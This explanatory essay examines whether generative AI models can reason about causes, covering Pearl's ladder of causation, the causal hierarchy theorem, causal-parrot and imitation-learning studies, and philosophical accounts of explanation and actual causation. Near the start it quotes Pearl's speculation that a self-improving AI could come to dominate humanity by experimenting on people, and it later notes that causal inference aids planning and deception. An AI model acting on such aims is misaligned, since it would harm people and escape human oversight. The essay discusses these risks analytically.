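# Whether AI systems can reason about why things happen, and how that would change their risks

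## Causes, why-questions and generative models

A generative model is a system trained to produce text, images or other data like the data it learned from. The best-known kind is the large language model, which underlies chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models write fluently about causes. Asked why bridges collapse or why a fever came back, they give answers that could have come from a textbook. Critics think these answers more or less repeat explanations that people worked out and wrote down, and that the models cannot work out a cause for themselves.

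Judea Pearl, a UCLA computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of cause and effect, is the critic most closely associated with this view. In *AI Can't Reason Why*, Pearl and Mackenzie (2018) argued that the machine-learning programs of the day could not tell whether a crowing rooster makes the sun rise or the other way around. Pearl has since softened parts of his case but kept the conclusion. In a January 2026 interview on the Making Sense podcast, *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (2026), he said that language models summarise accounts of the world that people have already written and do not discover such accounts from data. He did not expect more data and computing power to change that. The criticism has persisted through several generations of models. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by computer scientist Judea Pearl*, which covers GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, still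 calls what such systems do "an advanced form of curve fitting".

In the same interview, Pearl says he sees no computational obstacle to a machine that improves itself and ends up dominating humanity, and he connects this danger to the search for causes. In his view, an intelligent system has to explore its surroundings, much as a baby in a crib plays with a toy to find out why it makes a noise. People are part of those surroundings, and he knows of nothing that would stop the system from playing with them too.

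The claim under examination is that current generative models cannot reason about why things happen, and that the risks they pose would change if they could. Either part could be true without the other. If models already reason about causes to some degree, their risks may already be changing. If they do not, defenders of the claim must still show that this inability keeps the models from doing harm, since many harms might require no causal reasoning.

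### How developers train a language model

In the first stage of training, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. At each point, the training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers so that it gives more probability to the token that comes next. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, stresses that the resulting model continues a text rather than answering it. Given a quiz question, it is likely to produce another one, because quiz questions come in lists.

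Several further stages turn this predictor into an assistant. Developers usually train it first on examples of instructions and good responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In one version, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns from their choices how to score them. In another, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether the answer to a mathematics problem matches the correct one or whether code passes its tests.

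The Chinese company DeepSeek took this second method unusually far. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, DeepSeek started with a model that only predicted text and trained it into R1-Zero using only rule-based rewards for correct answers and proper format, without any human-written examples of reasoning. R1-Zero reasoned well but wrote badly, mixing English and Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the four training stages that DeepSeek used to fix this: training on a few thousand conversational examples, reinforcement learning on reasoning, another round of training on examples, and a final round of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness.

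The predictive stage of training raises the suspicion that language models merely repeat causal claims, because it rewards anything that helps predict the next word, and human writing is full of causal claims that people have already worked out. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with altitude and temperature. A researcher could collect readings from many towns and mountain ranges and use a suitable algorithm to infer that altitude affects temperature, or could look it up on Wikipedia. A language model does something like looking it up, and it absorbs false statements as readily as true ones. According to the paper, this explains why models sometimes get causal questions right and sometimes get them wrong.

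Reinforcement learning weakens the suspicion somewhat. In this stage, a model acts and is trained on the result, which is closer to experimenting than to reading. The stage also matters more than it used to, because improvements in capability increasingly come from training after the initial stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the International AI Safety Report. But the automatic checks mostly cover mathematics and code. Passing a test suite may teach a model what its edits do to a program, but not what a drug does to a patient. Whether skill in the first area carries over to the second is an empirical question.

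### Three levels of question

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels, called the causal hierarchy or "ladder of causation": association, intervention and counterfactual. A hypothetical hospital example shows how the levels differ.

The hospital has 1,000 patients with the same disease, half severe and half mild. Its doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Among severe patients, 50% recover with treatment and 40% without. Among mild patients, 90% recover with treatment and 80% without.

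| | Treated | Of whom recover | Untreated | Of whom recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (500) | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild (500) | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| All (1,000) | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 360 (72%) |

**Association** is what we can infer about one thing from seeing another, written P(Y | X). Here the probability of recovery is 58% given treatment and 72% given no treatment. A forecaster who knows only that a patient received the treatment is right to expect a worse outcome, because the treatment is a sign of severe illness.

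It would be bad advice, because treated patients do ten points better in both groups. The overall figures point the other way because severity affects both who gets the treatment and who recovers. A common cause like this, which makes an association differ from the effect of one thing on the other, is called a confounder. *What AI still can't do* (MIT Technology Review, 2020) describes the same problem facing anthropologists who want to know whether living with a grandmother benefits a child. They cannot simply compare children with and without a grandmother at home, since grandmothers may be more likely to move in where the children need most help.

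**Intervention** means setting a variable from outside instead of observing it, written do(X = x). Suppose the hospital decides to treat everyone. The decision does not alter how many patients are severe, so the recovery rate would be half of 50% plus half of 90%, or 70%. If it treated nobody, the rate would be half of 40% plus half of 80%, or 60%. (Under the doctors' current practice it is 65%.) Pearl gives the general formula, where X is treatment, Y recovery and Z severity:

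P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z), summed over the values z of Z.

The association uses the same recovery rates with different weights. Of the treated patients, 80% are severe, so the observed recovery rate is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%. The intervention instead weights the rates by the proportions of severe and non-severe patients in the whole hospital.

The formula is right only if severity is the sole common cause of treatment and recovery, and nothing in the table shows that it is. Pearl points out that for three variables connected in this way, the data cannot test the assumptions, so the answer depends entirely on the assumed structure. His argument that data alone cannot reveal causes starts from this point. A randomised trial avoids the problem by assigning treatment at random, which removes the link between severity and treatment. In this hospital, a large enough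 trial would find 70% and 60% without measuring severity.

Reinforcement learning partly reaches this level, because the system observes the results of its own actions. Pearl put it at "level one and three-fourths" in an interview with his co-author, *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023). He said a chess program can learn which of its moves improve the odds of checkmate but can infer nothing about a move it has not tried. That seems too strict, at least for chess, and in 2018 he and Mackenzie had acknowledged that machines could reach higher levels in closed domains with fixed rules.

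**Counterfactual** questions concern what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. An example is whether a severe patient who received the treatment and recovered would have recovered without it. Her recovery is information about her, so the probability may differ from 40%, the recovery rate of untreated severe patients.

Suppose the hospital runs a perfect experiment, with any number of severe patients and treatment assigned by coin toss, and finds that 50% recover with treatment and 40% without. If *a* is the share of severe patients who would recover either way, then 50% − *a* would recover only if treated, 40% − *a* would recover only if untreated, and the remaining 10% + *a* would not recover in either case. Every value of *a* from 0 to 40% fits these results. Our patient belongs to the 50% who recover when treated, so the probability that she would have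 recovered anyway is *a* divided by 50%, which can be anything from 0 to 80%.

At one end of that range, the treatment rescues half of all severe patients and harms another 40%, while at the other it rescues 10% and harms nobody. A larger trial would not reveal which is true, because no patient can both take the treatment and go without it.

Tian and Pearl (2013) derived the general result in *Probabilities of Causation*. They define the probability of necessity as the chance that an outcome would not have occurred without the supposed cause, given that both in fact occurred. Where there is no confounding, its lower limit is the difference between the two recovery rates divided by the rate with treatment, which here is 10% over 50%, or 0.2. Its upper limit is 1. These limits are sharp, meaning that only further assumptions can narrow them. Assuming that the treatment never prevents a recovery,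 for example, fixes *a* at 40% and makes the answer exactly 80%.

Courts face this question whenever they ask whether an exposure caused a particular person's illness. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required the exposure to more than double the risk. If there is no confounding, meeting that threshold guarantees a probability of necessity above one half.

What would settle the patient's case is a **structural causal model**. It consists of variables, equations saying how each variable comes about from its causes, and a probability distribution over the influences left out of the model. For the hospital, one equation makes treatment depend on severity and chance. Another makes recovery depend on severity, treatment and a number *u*, spread evenly between 0 and 1, that stands for everything else about the patient. Here are two versions of the recovery equation for severe cases:

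- Version A: a treated patient recovers if *u* is below 0.5, an untreated one if *u* is below 0.4.
- Version B: a treated patient recovers if *u* is below 0.5, an untreated one if *u* is 0.6 or more.

Both versions yield recovery rates of 50% and 40%, and both have the same diagram of what influences what. To answer the counterfactual, we first use what happened to narrow down *u*. The patient recovered with treatment, so her *u* is below 0.5. We then delete the equation for treatment, set treatment to "none", and work out recovery again. Under version A she would have recovered with probability 80%, and under version B she certainly would not have. A causal quantity is identifiable when the available data and the assumed causal structure fix it uniquely. Here they fix the 70% for treating everyone but not the answer about this patient.

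### Four abilities under one name

Critics who say that a machine cannot reason about why things happen may mean that it lacks one or more of four abilities. These are easy to confuse because a competent doctor has all of them, but they can occur separately. A pocket drug guide contains causal facts but cannot draw inferences from them, and a statistics package can compute the 70% without containing any medical facts.

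Knowing causal facts is the least contested ability. Language models can state that altitude lowers temperature or that severe illness makes recovery less likely, and people who compare the models to parrots accept this. The dispute is over what a correct answer proves. If the answer was in the training text, a model could produce it by recall as well as by reasoning, so the problem of telling reasoning from imitation begins with this ability.

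Inferring effects from a given causal structure is different because the question supplies all the information needed. For example, someone describes the hospital, says what influences what, and asks how many patients would recover if everyone were treated. Pearl's test case is a firing squad in which a captain signals, two riflemen fire, and either shot would kill. The question is whether the prisoner would have lived if the first rifleman had held back. Pearl told Mackenzie in 2023 that ChatGPT eventually gave an "A+ answer", but that he would have to start from scratch with a problem about inoculation that had the same structure. This was his impression of one early system, with no experiment behind it, but it suggests a good test, which is to keep the structure and change the story. Most tests of how well language models handle interventions and counterfactuals probe this ability to infer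 effects from a given structure. The ability also matters most for planning and deception, since a planner has to work out what would follow from actions it has not taken.

In discovery, the system would have to work out the causal structure for itself, including that severity drives both treatment and recovery. Pearl's argument about the limits of data concerns this ability, as does his complaint in the 2026 interview that language models receive doctors' interpretations of hospital data rather than the data itself. In Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, he expected people to program causal models into machines first, perhaps within ten years, and machines to propose and test their own models only after that. Claims that AI systems make scientific discoveries are also relevant to this ability, as are the theorems about whether a capable agent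 that acts well under changing conditions must have learned the causal structure of its surroundings.

Explaining why something happened also requires choosing among its causes, because a why-question usually has too many true answers. In Stanford HAI's *Humans Use Counterfactuals to Reason About Causality. Can AI?* (2024), the psychologist Tobias Gerstenberg argues that people hear "A caused B" as a claim that B would not have happened without A, and that they also expect the speaker to choose well among the causes. Citing the Big Bang, for example, explains almost nothing, even though it is a cause of everything. If the recovered patient's family ask why she got better when the woman in the next bed, who had the same treatment, did not, "because of the treatment" doesn't answer their question, even if the treatment did save her. Philosophers disagree about what makes a cause the right one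 to cite. Their disagreement matters in practice for proposals to build AI systems that explain the world but do not act in it, because those systems would have to explain well, and also discover the cause when nobody yet knows it.

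## The argument that data alone cannot reveal causes

Pearl's case against machine learning began as a piece of mathematics. In 2018 he told Quanta Magazine that machines need causal models to reason about interventions because associations are not enough, and he called this "a mathematical fact, not opinion". Applied to generative models, the argument runs as follows:

1. Data from a lower level of the causal hierarchy do not settle questions at a higher level.
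2. Generative models receive only data from the lowest level.
3. Generative models therefore cannot answer why-questions, which belong to the higher levels, however large they grow.

If the premises are true, there is little point in testing whether the latest model can reason about causes, because its right answers would be luck and a bigger model would only forecast better. Researchers have since proved a precise version of the claim about levels. The claim about what generative models receive has held up much less well, and Pearl has given up most of it.

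### Two lights on a panel

Suppose a control panel has two lights, X and Y. Each is on half of the time, and they agree 90% of the time. So both are on 45% of the time, both are off 45%, and each is on alone 5%. Anyone who watches the panel for a while can predict Y well from X, because when X is on, Y is on with probability 0.9.

Here are two ways to wire such a panel:

- Wiring A: a random signal turns X on or off, and X controls Y through a relay. One time in ten the relay fails and puts Y in the opposite state.
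- Wiring B: a hidden random signal controls both lights. X always follows it, and Y follows it through a relay that fails one time in ten. Nothing connects X to Y.

If we force X on, Y comes on with probability 0.9 under wiring A. Under wiring B, forcing X on doesn't affect Y, which is still on half of the time. So P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is 0.9 for both panels, but P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.9 for wiring A and 0.5 for wiring B.

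Watching the lights for longer doesn't help. A million observations would give a more precise estimate of the 90%, but both wirings produce 90%. A more powerful computer with the same data couldn't tell the two wirings apart either.

The observations still narrow the answer. In the 45% of cases where both lights are on, forcing X on changes nothing, so Y would still be on. In the 5% where X is on alone, Y would still be off. In the other half, X is off, and we don't know what forcing it on would do. The probability that Y would be on if we forced X on must therefore lie between 0.45 and 0.95. Data from the lower level often narrow the answer to a range like this.

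### The causal hierarchy theorem

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) proves that the panel is typical. The paper first defines what it would mean for a higher level to "collapse" to a lower one. The true model is the structural causal model that generates the data. The higher level collapses if every structural causal model of the same observable variables that matches the true model on all lower-level facts also matches it on all higher-level facts. Complete knowledge of the lower level would then be enough to answer every higher-level question.

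According to the causal hierarchy theorem, a level of the hierarchy almost never collapses to a lower one. The theorem covers structural causal models with finitely many variables and values and no causal loops. Models that agree on every counterfactual count as a single point in a space. In that space, the set of models with a collapse has Lebesgue measure (a generalisation of length, area and volume) zero. A line across a square has measure zero in the same sense, because it has no area. Someone who picked a model at random from any smooth probability distribution would have probability zero of picking one with a collapse.

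A result that holds outside a set of measure zero can still have exceptions, but here they are narrower than the wording suggests. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that the level of intervention never collapses to the level of association. Whatever the true model is, another model always produces the same observations but gives different answers about interventions. If the observed variables depend on one another, we can build a rival model in which one hidden variable produces them all, much as in wiring B.

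Even when two variables show no association, one may still affect the other. In one example, half of the patients receive a treatment, half recover, and the two are statistically independent. These figures fit a model in which the treatment has no effect, but they also fit one in which giving it to everyone would raise the recovery rate from one half to three quarters.

The exceptions all occur at the next step up, from interventions to counterfactuals. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) gives the simplest kind, a model in which nothing happens by chance. If a system behaves identically on every run, an experiment today shows what would have happened yesterday. Some computer programs come close to this, so a programmer can check whether a crash would have occurred without a certain line by deleting the line and running the program again. Real mechanisms also need not be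 drawn at random from a smooth distribution, so "almost never" describes the space of possible models, not how often exceptions occur in the world. The theorem's typical case is realistic for patients, because they differ in ways that no one has measured.

The theorem also supports the phrase "however large they grow". Bareinboim and colleagues note that a system restricted to one level cannot reach a higher one by using more computing time, memory or data. Replacing many detailed variables with a few broad ones does not help either, since *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) extends the theorem to that case.

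An assumption about the causal structure does help. Researchers in causal inference work out which assumptions, combined with which data, are enough to answer which questions. In the hospital example, it was enough to assume that severity was the only common cause. Some assumptions even let researchers infer from observations which of two things causes the other. For altitude and temperature, Zečević and colleagues mention a method that assumes straight-line effects and random influences that do not follow a bell curve. Its conclusion is reliable only to the extent that those assumptions hold.

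### What text adds

Describing machine learning as working from the lowest level was reasonable in 2018. Pearl's examples were programs that label images of cats and tigers or predict how something will develop. Language models learn from text, which can include explanations of what causes what. If a technician has taped a note inside the panel explaining that X controls Y through a relay that fails one time in ten, anyone who reads it can answer 0.9 without touching a switch. The theorem still holds, because it concerns what follows from records of the lights, and the note is a report by someone who knew the wiring.

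Much of the text that language models learn from is about causes, including reports of randomised trials, accident investigations and arguments over whether a patient would have lived with earlier treatment. In one sense this is still observational data, because the model observes which words follow which. But those words can describe interventions and counterfactuals in the world.

Pearl accepted this in his 2023 interview with Mackenzie. He said he had needed to reconsider his proof because he had not allowed for causal information in the training text. He said the ladder's restrictions "do not hold anymore because the data is text". He compared this to learning from teachers who cannot experiment and who learned what they know from books.

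Pearl's other concession was that reinforcement learning trains machines on interventions. Bareinboim and colleagues list it as the typical form of machine learning at the second level. Pearl rated it lower, at "one and three-fourths", partly because of his point about untried chess moves and partly because he thinks that such a system, without a causal model, cannot predict the result of two actions together from the result of each alone. This second reason has some merit, since two drugs may each lower blood pressure safely but be dangerous together, and separate trials of each would not reveal it. For most questions about the world outside mathematics and code, however, a language model's knowledge of interventions probably comes more from text about them than from reinforcement learning.

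In 2023, Pearl still objected that ChatGPT has no causal model of its own, meaning a structure into which it could fit new knowledge. He therefore doubted that it could apply its firing-squad answer to inoculation. People, in his view, are born with a causal model, or a template for one, and update it as they learn.

In *Free Will, LLMs & Intelligence*, a podcast interview by Molak from the spring of 2024, he said that language models are not constrained by the ladder because they can copy the causal models of the people who wrote their training text. Where no text matches the question, he said, they mix several people's models into a "salad of associations". He did not claim to know how this mixing works and thought that researchers would have to experiment with it as a black box. He restated the idea of copying in the January 2026 Making Sense interview, where he described language models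 as summarisers.

His conclusion has changed less than his argument for it. His 2018 argument was about what anyone could learn from a certain kind of data. Since 2023 he has mostly relied on two other complaints. The first is that language models got their causal knowledge from people. This is largely true, but people also get most of their causal knowledge from others. Few doctors, for example, have run the trials behind the drugs they prescribe. The second is that the models cannot apply what they know to a new case. That would be a serious failing, but it is a prediction about behaviour that experiments can test. Experiments can also test his expectation that more data and computing power will not help. He may be right, but he has granted that text carries information from the higher levels, so the theorem alone cannot support that expectation.

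### Causal parrots

Zečević and colleagues based a hypothesis about how language models answer causal questions on the point about text. Causal inference requires causal assumptions, and they ask what happens when the data themselves contain those assumptions, a possibility they call a "loop hole" in the theorem.

One example is the correlation of 0.79 between how much chocolate a country eats per person and how many Nobel laureates it has for its population. The numbers fit a structural causal model in which chocolate produces laureates, but they fit equally well a model in which national wealth raises both, which is surely closer to the truth. A program given only the numbers cannot determine which model is right. If it is also given an article that explains the correlation by wealth, it can repeat that explanation.

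"Causal Parrots: Large Language Models May Talk Causality But Are Not Causal" formalizes this with a "meta SCM", a structural causal model whose variables can themselves be causal facts. An ordinary model might have altitude and temperature as variables. A meta model might have the fact that altitude affects temperature as one variable and the sentences people write about mountains as another. Because the fact influences the sentences, a system that learns which words go together can pick up traces of it. The paper calls these traces "correlations of causal facts" and conjectures that they explain the success whenever a language model succeeds at causal inference. On this view the model is a "causal parrot" that repeats causal facts from its training text, and the paper reports that the models it tested were weak even at that.

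The hypothesis explains well how a model can know why mountains are cold, but it gives less support to the claim in the paper's abstract that language models "cannot be causal". The paper defines a system as causal with respect to a question if it answers with the right fact about an intervention, wherever that fact came from, so a model that correctly recites such facts meets the definition. The intended claim is that the ability does not extend beyond the recited facts. This is an unproven conjecture about models from 2023 and earlier.

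They also argue that language models are not structural causal models because nothing in their design specifies equations for causal mechanisms. That is true of the design, but training may produce internal computations that nobody designed. We would have to examine those computations in a trained model to find out whether any of them function as such equations.

### Learning to experiment by imitation

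In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues asked whether a system could not only repeat the results of other people's experiments but also learn from them how to run its own. They compared this to becoming a scientist by reading about past discoveries in a textbook and then making new ones. They were partly replying to an earlier version of the parrot argument, according to which we should not expect language models to generalise causal ability.

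In their formal argument, an expert faces many systems, each with a different causal structure. For each system, the expert first sets every variable in turn and watches what changes, then uses the results to reach a goal. The first step is a fixed routine, so a learner can easily copy it. Carrying it out on a new system gives the learner all the information it needs about that system's structure. The learner can then, in principle, reach the goal, although it still has to make correct use of results it has never seen before.

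To test this, the researchers built an environment with five variables, A to E, and drew a new causal structure for every episode. The system had enough steps to intervene on each variable once, and was then told to make a particular variable as large as possible. During training it never acted, but only learned to predict what an expert would do. The researchers excluded from training every structure in which D influenced E, even indirectly. They then tested the system on structures in which D was the strongest influence on E, and asked it to maximise E.

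The system earned close to the highest possible reward. Simple tricks can also earn some reward in this environment, so the researchers compared the system's choices with those of four tricks, such as repeating whichever action had earlier produced the highest value, or relying on correlations. The system's choices were much closer to the expert's than to those of any trick. In a harder version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the system experimented on those five even when that combination was new to it.

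Some of the experiments used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict the next word. When its prompt included a few examples of experimentation, along with explanations and reasoning, the model applied the strategy to new cases.

None of this conflicts with the causal hierarchy theorem. The expert's records describe interventions and their results, so they are not data from the lowest level. The system learned about D and E by intervening at test time, and when the researchers let it only observe then, it could no longer do the task. These were also tiny, artificial systems with an unlimited supply of flawless demonstrations, whereas scientists have to decide which variables to consider and often cannot set them at will.

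Still, the result suggests that a system trained by imitation can do more than recite. No training example contained an influence of D on E, so the system could not have copied it. When Molak described this research to Pearl, Pearl answered that language models copy the causal models of authors. That could explain how a system repeats facts, but this one copied a method, as a person does when learning to run controlled trials from a textbook, and used it to find a fact that was not in its data.

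### Whether language models have refuted Pearl

Wu and Yu (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation* that GPT-4 disproved Pearl's critique. By their account, every stage of ChatGPT's training teaches it associations between pieces of text, which belong to the lowest level of Pearl's framework. The framework implied that such a system would fail at questions about interventions and counterfactuals, yet ChatGPT answers many of them well. They think Pearl overlooked a second way of reasoning about causes, which starts from recorded knowledge instead of measurements.

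This is a fair verdict on the 2018 prediction, and Pearl himself has conceded nearly as much. It does not undermine the theorem, and Wu and Yu do not claim that it does. They are also much less enthusiastic about language models than their headline claim suggests. In their view, displaying causal ability is different from having it, and ChatGPT is still doing a form of curve fitting. They also raise the more radical possibility that causal inference is itself a very abstract kind of pattern recognition. If so, calling something curve fitting would not show that it falls short of causal reasoning. They leave the question open.

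They propose combining the two approaches. The hardest part of using a structural causal model is usually drawing the diagram, because that takes expert knowledge that the data do not contain. Language models have absorbed a great deal of this knowledge and could suggest diagrams or criticise the ones people draw. The formal methods would then do the calculations. Pearl also told Molak that researchers know how to build such hybrids, though he had in mind using language models to approximate the functions that a causal analysis requires.

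### What the theorem rules out

The theorem shows that no general method can work out the effects of intervening on variables from observations alone, without causal assumptions. This applies to systems of any size. A program given only a million hospital records, with no background knowledge about disease or medicine, could not determine what the treatments do.

People cannot learn causes from data alone either, and the theorem applies equally to an epidemiologist and a neural network. Epidemiologists learn about causes because they also have background knowledge, other people's findings and the chance to run trials. Pearl would add an innate template for causal reasoning. A language model gets background knowledge and other people's findings from its training text, though unreliably, and it can run experiments if its developers connect it to a laboratory or a computer. The theorem cannot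 show whether training on text also gives the model anything like Pearl's template.

The theorem bears mainly on discovery, where it implies that new causal knowledge needs assumptions, experiments or both. It doesn't prevent a system from learning causal facts by reading them, or from inferring effects from a given structure, because the question then supplies the assumptions. It also has nothing to do with choosing which of many causes to mention. A system may still lack an ability that the theorem doesn't rule out.

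The theorem limits what even a system that can experiment freely can learn about counterfactuals. Without a further assumption, neither such a system nor the doctors in the hospital example could determine exactly how likely the severe patient was to recover untreated, no matter how many trials they ran.

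## What counts as an answer to a why-question

Suppose everyone accepts the hospital trial's finding that the treatment raises the recovery rate of severe patients by ten percentage points. Knowing the size of this effect helps the hospital decide whom to treat next. The recovered patient's family want to know why she got better, and they can't learn that from a difference between two groups. She might have recovered without the treatment. Even if she needed it, her recovery also depended on the ambulance arriving in time and on her heart being healthy, and the family presumably don't want a full list of causes.

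An explanation of an event concerns one occasion, whereas an estimate of an effect describes what generally happens when we change something. Anyone explaining an event has to decide which facts to include, and philosophers have argued since the 1940s about how to choose them.

### Deriving an event from laws

The modern debate began with Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, they proposed in 1948 that a scientific explanation is a deductive argument whose conclusion describes the thing to be explained. Its premises must be true, and at least one must be a law of nature without which the conclusion wouldn't follow. For example, to explain why a sample of gas expanded, we cite the law that gases expand when heated under constant pressure and add that this sample was heated under constant pressure.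 The argument shows that we should have expected the expansion, which for Hempel is how an explanation lets us understand why something happened.

An argument can meet Hempel's conditions for an explanation without explaining its conclusion. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a 15-metre flagpole casts a 15-metre shadow. We can derive the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the laws of light. We can also derive the height of the pole from the length of the shadow, using the same angle and laws. Both arguments meet the conditions, but the pole isn't 15 metres tall because of its shadow. If Hempel's conditions were enough, a machine that predicts events from laws would already be most of the way to explaining them.

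Wesley Salmon, another philosopher of science, added the case of John Jones, a man who regularly takes birth control pills. No man who does so becomes pregnant, so we can validly derive that Jones won't, but the pills have nothing to do with it. Salmon concluded that irrelevant facts are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations".

Hempel's conditions may also be too strict. "My knee hit the desk" explains why the inkwell tipped over, although nobody can state a law connecting the two events. Hempel replied that the speaker tacitly assumes such a law exists. Where laws make an outcome only probable, he required the probability to be high, so a patient's unlikely recovery would have no explanation.

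One response was to keep the derivations and add a condition. Philip Kitcher argued that science explains by deriving many phenomena from a few patterns of argument. Newton, for example, brought falling objects and orbiting planets under one theory. On this view, called unificationism, deriving a pole's height from its shadow doesn't explain the height, because we already have a pattern that traces the size of poles, mountains and stars to how they formed and what happened to them later. Adding a second pattern based on shadows would give us no new conclusions, and replacing the first pattern with it would lose many, since plenty of objects cast no useful shadow.

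The solar system is a harder case for Kitcher. With Newton's laws, we can calculate where the planets will be in a century from where they are now, or where they are now from where they will be in a century. Both calculations use the same laws and the same kinds of facts, so they are equally unified, yet we ordinarily think that the present explains the future and not the reverse. This is a problem for Kitcher even if fundamental physics has no preferred direction here, because he wanted to derive our ordinary causal judgements from unification, and in this case he can't. Unification may still help to explain why Newton's account of a falling rock seems deeper than "someone dropped it".

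### What would have been different

James Woodward's interventionist account starts with causes. In his view, an explanation shows what would have been different if we had changed the conditions through an intervention in Pearl's sense. If we cut the pole down to 10 metres, the shadow shrinks to 10 metres. If we shorten the shadow by building a wall across it, the pole stays as it was. Taking Jones off the pills wouldn't make him pregnant. So the account handles both of the cases that troubled Hempel. It also doesn't require exceptionless laws, only relationships that hold under some range of changes. This suits biology, where widely used generalisations such as Mendel's law of segregation have known exceptions.

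A structural causal model contains this kind of information, so Woodward's account fits well with the methods described so far. But some why-questions leave us nothing to intervene on. One example is why adding up the first few odd numbers always gives a perfect square (1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9). If a square of dots has *k* dots on each side, we can make it one dot larger each way by adding *k* dots along one side, *k* along an adjacent side and one in the corner between them. That makes 2*k* + 1 dots, the next odd number. This explains the pattern, but nothing in it is an event or a cause, and we can't change what 1 + 3 equals to see what follows.

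Mathematics can also explain facts about the physical world. In the eighteenth century, nobody could find a walk through Königsberg that crossed each of its seven bridges exactly once. Every time a walker passes through a district, she uses one bridge to enter and another to leave, so only the districts where she starts and finishes can have an odd number of bridges. All four of Königsberg's districts had an odd number, so the walk was impossible. A defender of Woodward can point out that removing one bridge would have made it possible, so part of this explanation concerns what would have been different, but the rest is a theorem that no intervention could change.

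Philosophers disagree about how common non-causal explanations are in science. Woodward and Ross (2021), in *Notes to Scientific Explanation*, accept that if such explanations exist, a theory of explanation needs more than a better theory of causation. A system could in principle be good at explaining theorems and bad at explaining illnesses, or the reverse, so a test of one is weak evidence about the other.

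### Why this rather than that

We also can't judge an answer without knowing exactly what the question was. Sylvain Bromberger, in the 1960s, and Bas van Fraassen, in a 1980 book, built their theories of explanation around why-questions. For van Fraassen, such a question has a topic (what happened), a contrast class (the alternatives that the person asking has in mind) and a relevance relation (the kind of answer wanted, such as a cause or a purpose). A good answer is true and favours the topic over the alternatives. The family's question changes with the contrast:

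| Why did she recover… | A good answer might be |
|---|---|
| …rather than stay ill? | The treatment worked, and she would not have recovered without it |
| …when the woman in the next bed, who had the same treatment, did not? | The other woman's infection was resistant to the drug |
| …this week rather than last week? | She started the treatment on Monday |

All three answers could be true of the same recovery, and each would be a poor reply to the other two questions.

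Van Fraassen told a story about a tower whose builder chose its height so that its shadow would reach a certain length, and suggested that in this context the shadow's length explains the tower's height. Kitcher and Salmon replied that the builder's *wish* for such a shadow, which came before the tower, explains the height. They also objected that van Fraassen placed no limits on the relevance relation, so someone could define a relation of "astral influence" and explain a person's death by the positions of the planets. His defenders can answer that current science rules out such a relation, but then the theory is little help when scientists disagree about whether a model explains something.

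I think many readers would agree that the sensible position is a less radical one, in which our interests determine which question we are asking but not which answers are right once that question is fully specified.

 This distinction matters for chatbots, because developers train them partly on which answers people prefer. An astrologer might prefer the answer about the planets.

### Which event caused the outcome

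To say what caused a particular event, we need a definition of *actual causation*, the relation between one event and another that it caused. The obvious test, which lawyers call the but-for test, is whether the outcome would have happened without the supposed cause.

Pearl's firing squad example shows why this counterfactual test isn't enough. Two riflemen shoot a prisoner on their captain's signal, and either shot alone would have killed him, which philosophers call overdetermination. If the first rifleman had held back, the prisoner would still have died, so the first shot fails the test, and the second fails for the same reason. The captain's signal passes, so by this test the signal caused the death but neither bullet did. We can answer every counterfactual question about the case correctly and still not have a sensible list of causes.

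Pre-emption is a different problem. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) takes an example from the philosophers L. A. Paul and Ned Hall, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim was perfect, so the bottle would have shattered even if Suzy hadn't thrown. Her throw therefore fails the but-for test, although it plainly broke the bottle.

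Halpern and Pearl (2000), in *Causes and Explanations*, proposed a definition based on structural equations to deal with such cases. Halpern's later version is the simplest. An event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. We can hold some set of other variables (possibly none) at the values they actually had, so that changing the event would then have prevented the outcome.
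3. The event contains nothing superfluous. Without this condition, "dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing" could count as the cause of a fire.

To apply the definition to the bottle, we need equations that describe how it broke:

- Suzy's rock hits if Suzy throws.
- Billy's rock hits if Billy throws and Suzy's rock does not hit.
- The bottle shatters if either rock hits.

Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and suppose that Suzy doesn't throw, neither rock hits and the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw doesn't pass the same test because Suzy's rock actually hit, so the bottle still shatters without his throw, whichever actual facts we hold fixed.

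The earlier and later versions of the definition treat the firing squad differently. Halpern discusses a forest fire with the same structure, in which a dropped match and a bolt of lightning would each have been enough. The earlier versions let us set other variables to values they did not actually have. We can therefore imagine that the second rifleman held back, in which case whether the prisoner dies depends on the first, so each shot is a cause. The later version only lets us hold other variables at their actual values, and the second rifleman did fire. Only the two shots together meet the conditions, so each shot is *part* of a cause. Halpern thinks that what we call causes in everyday speech often correspond to such parts.

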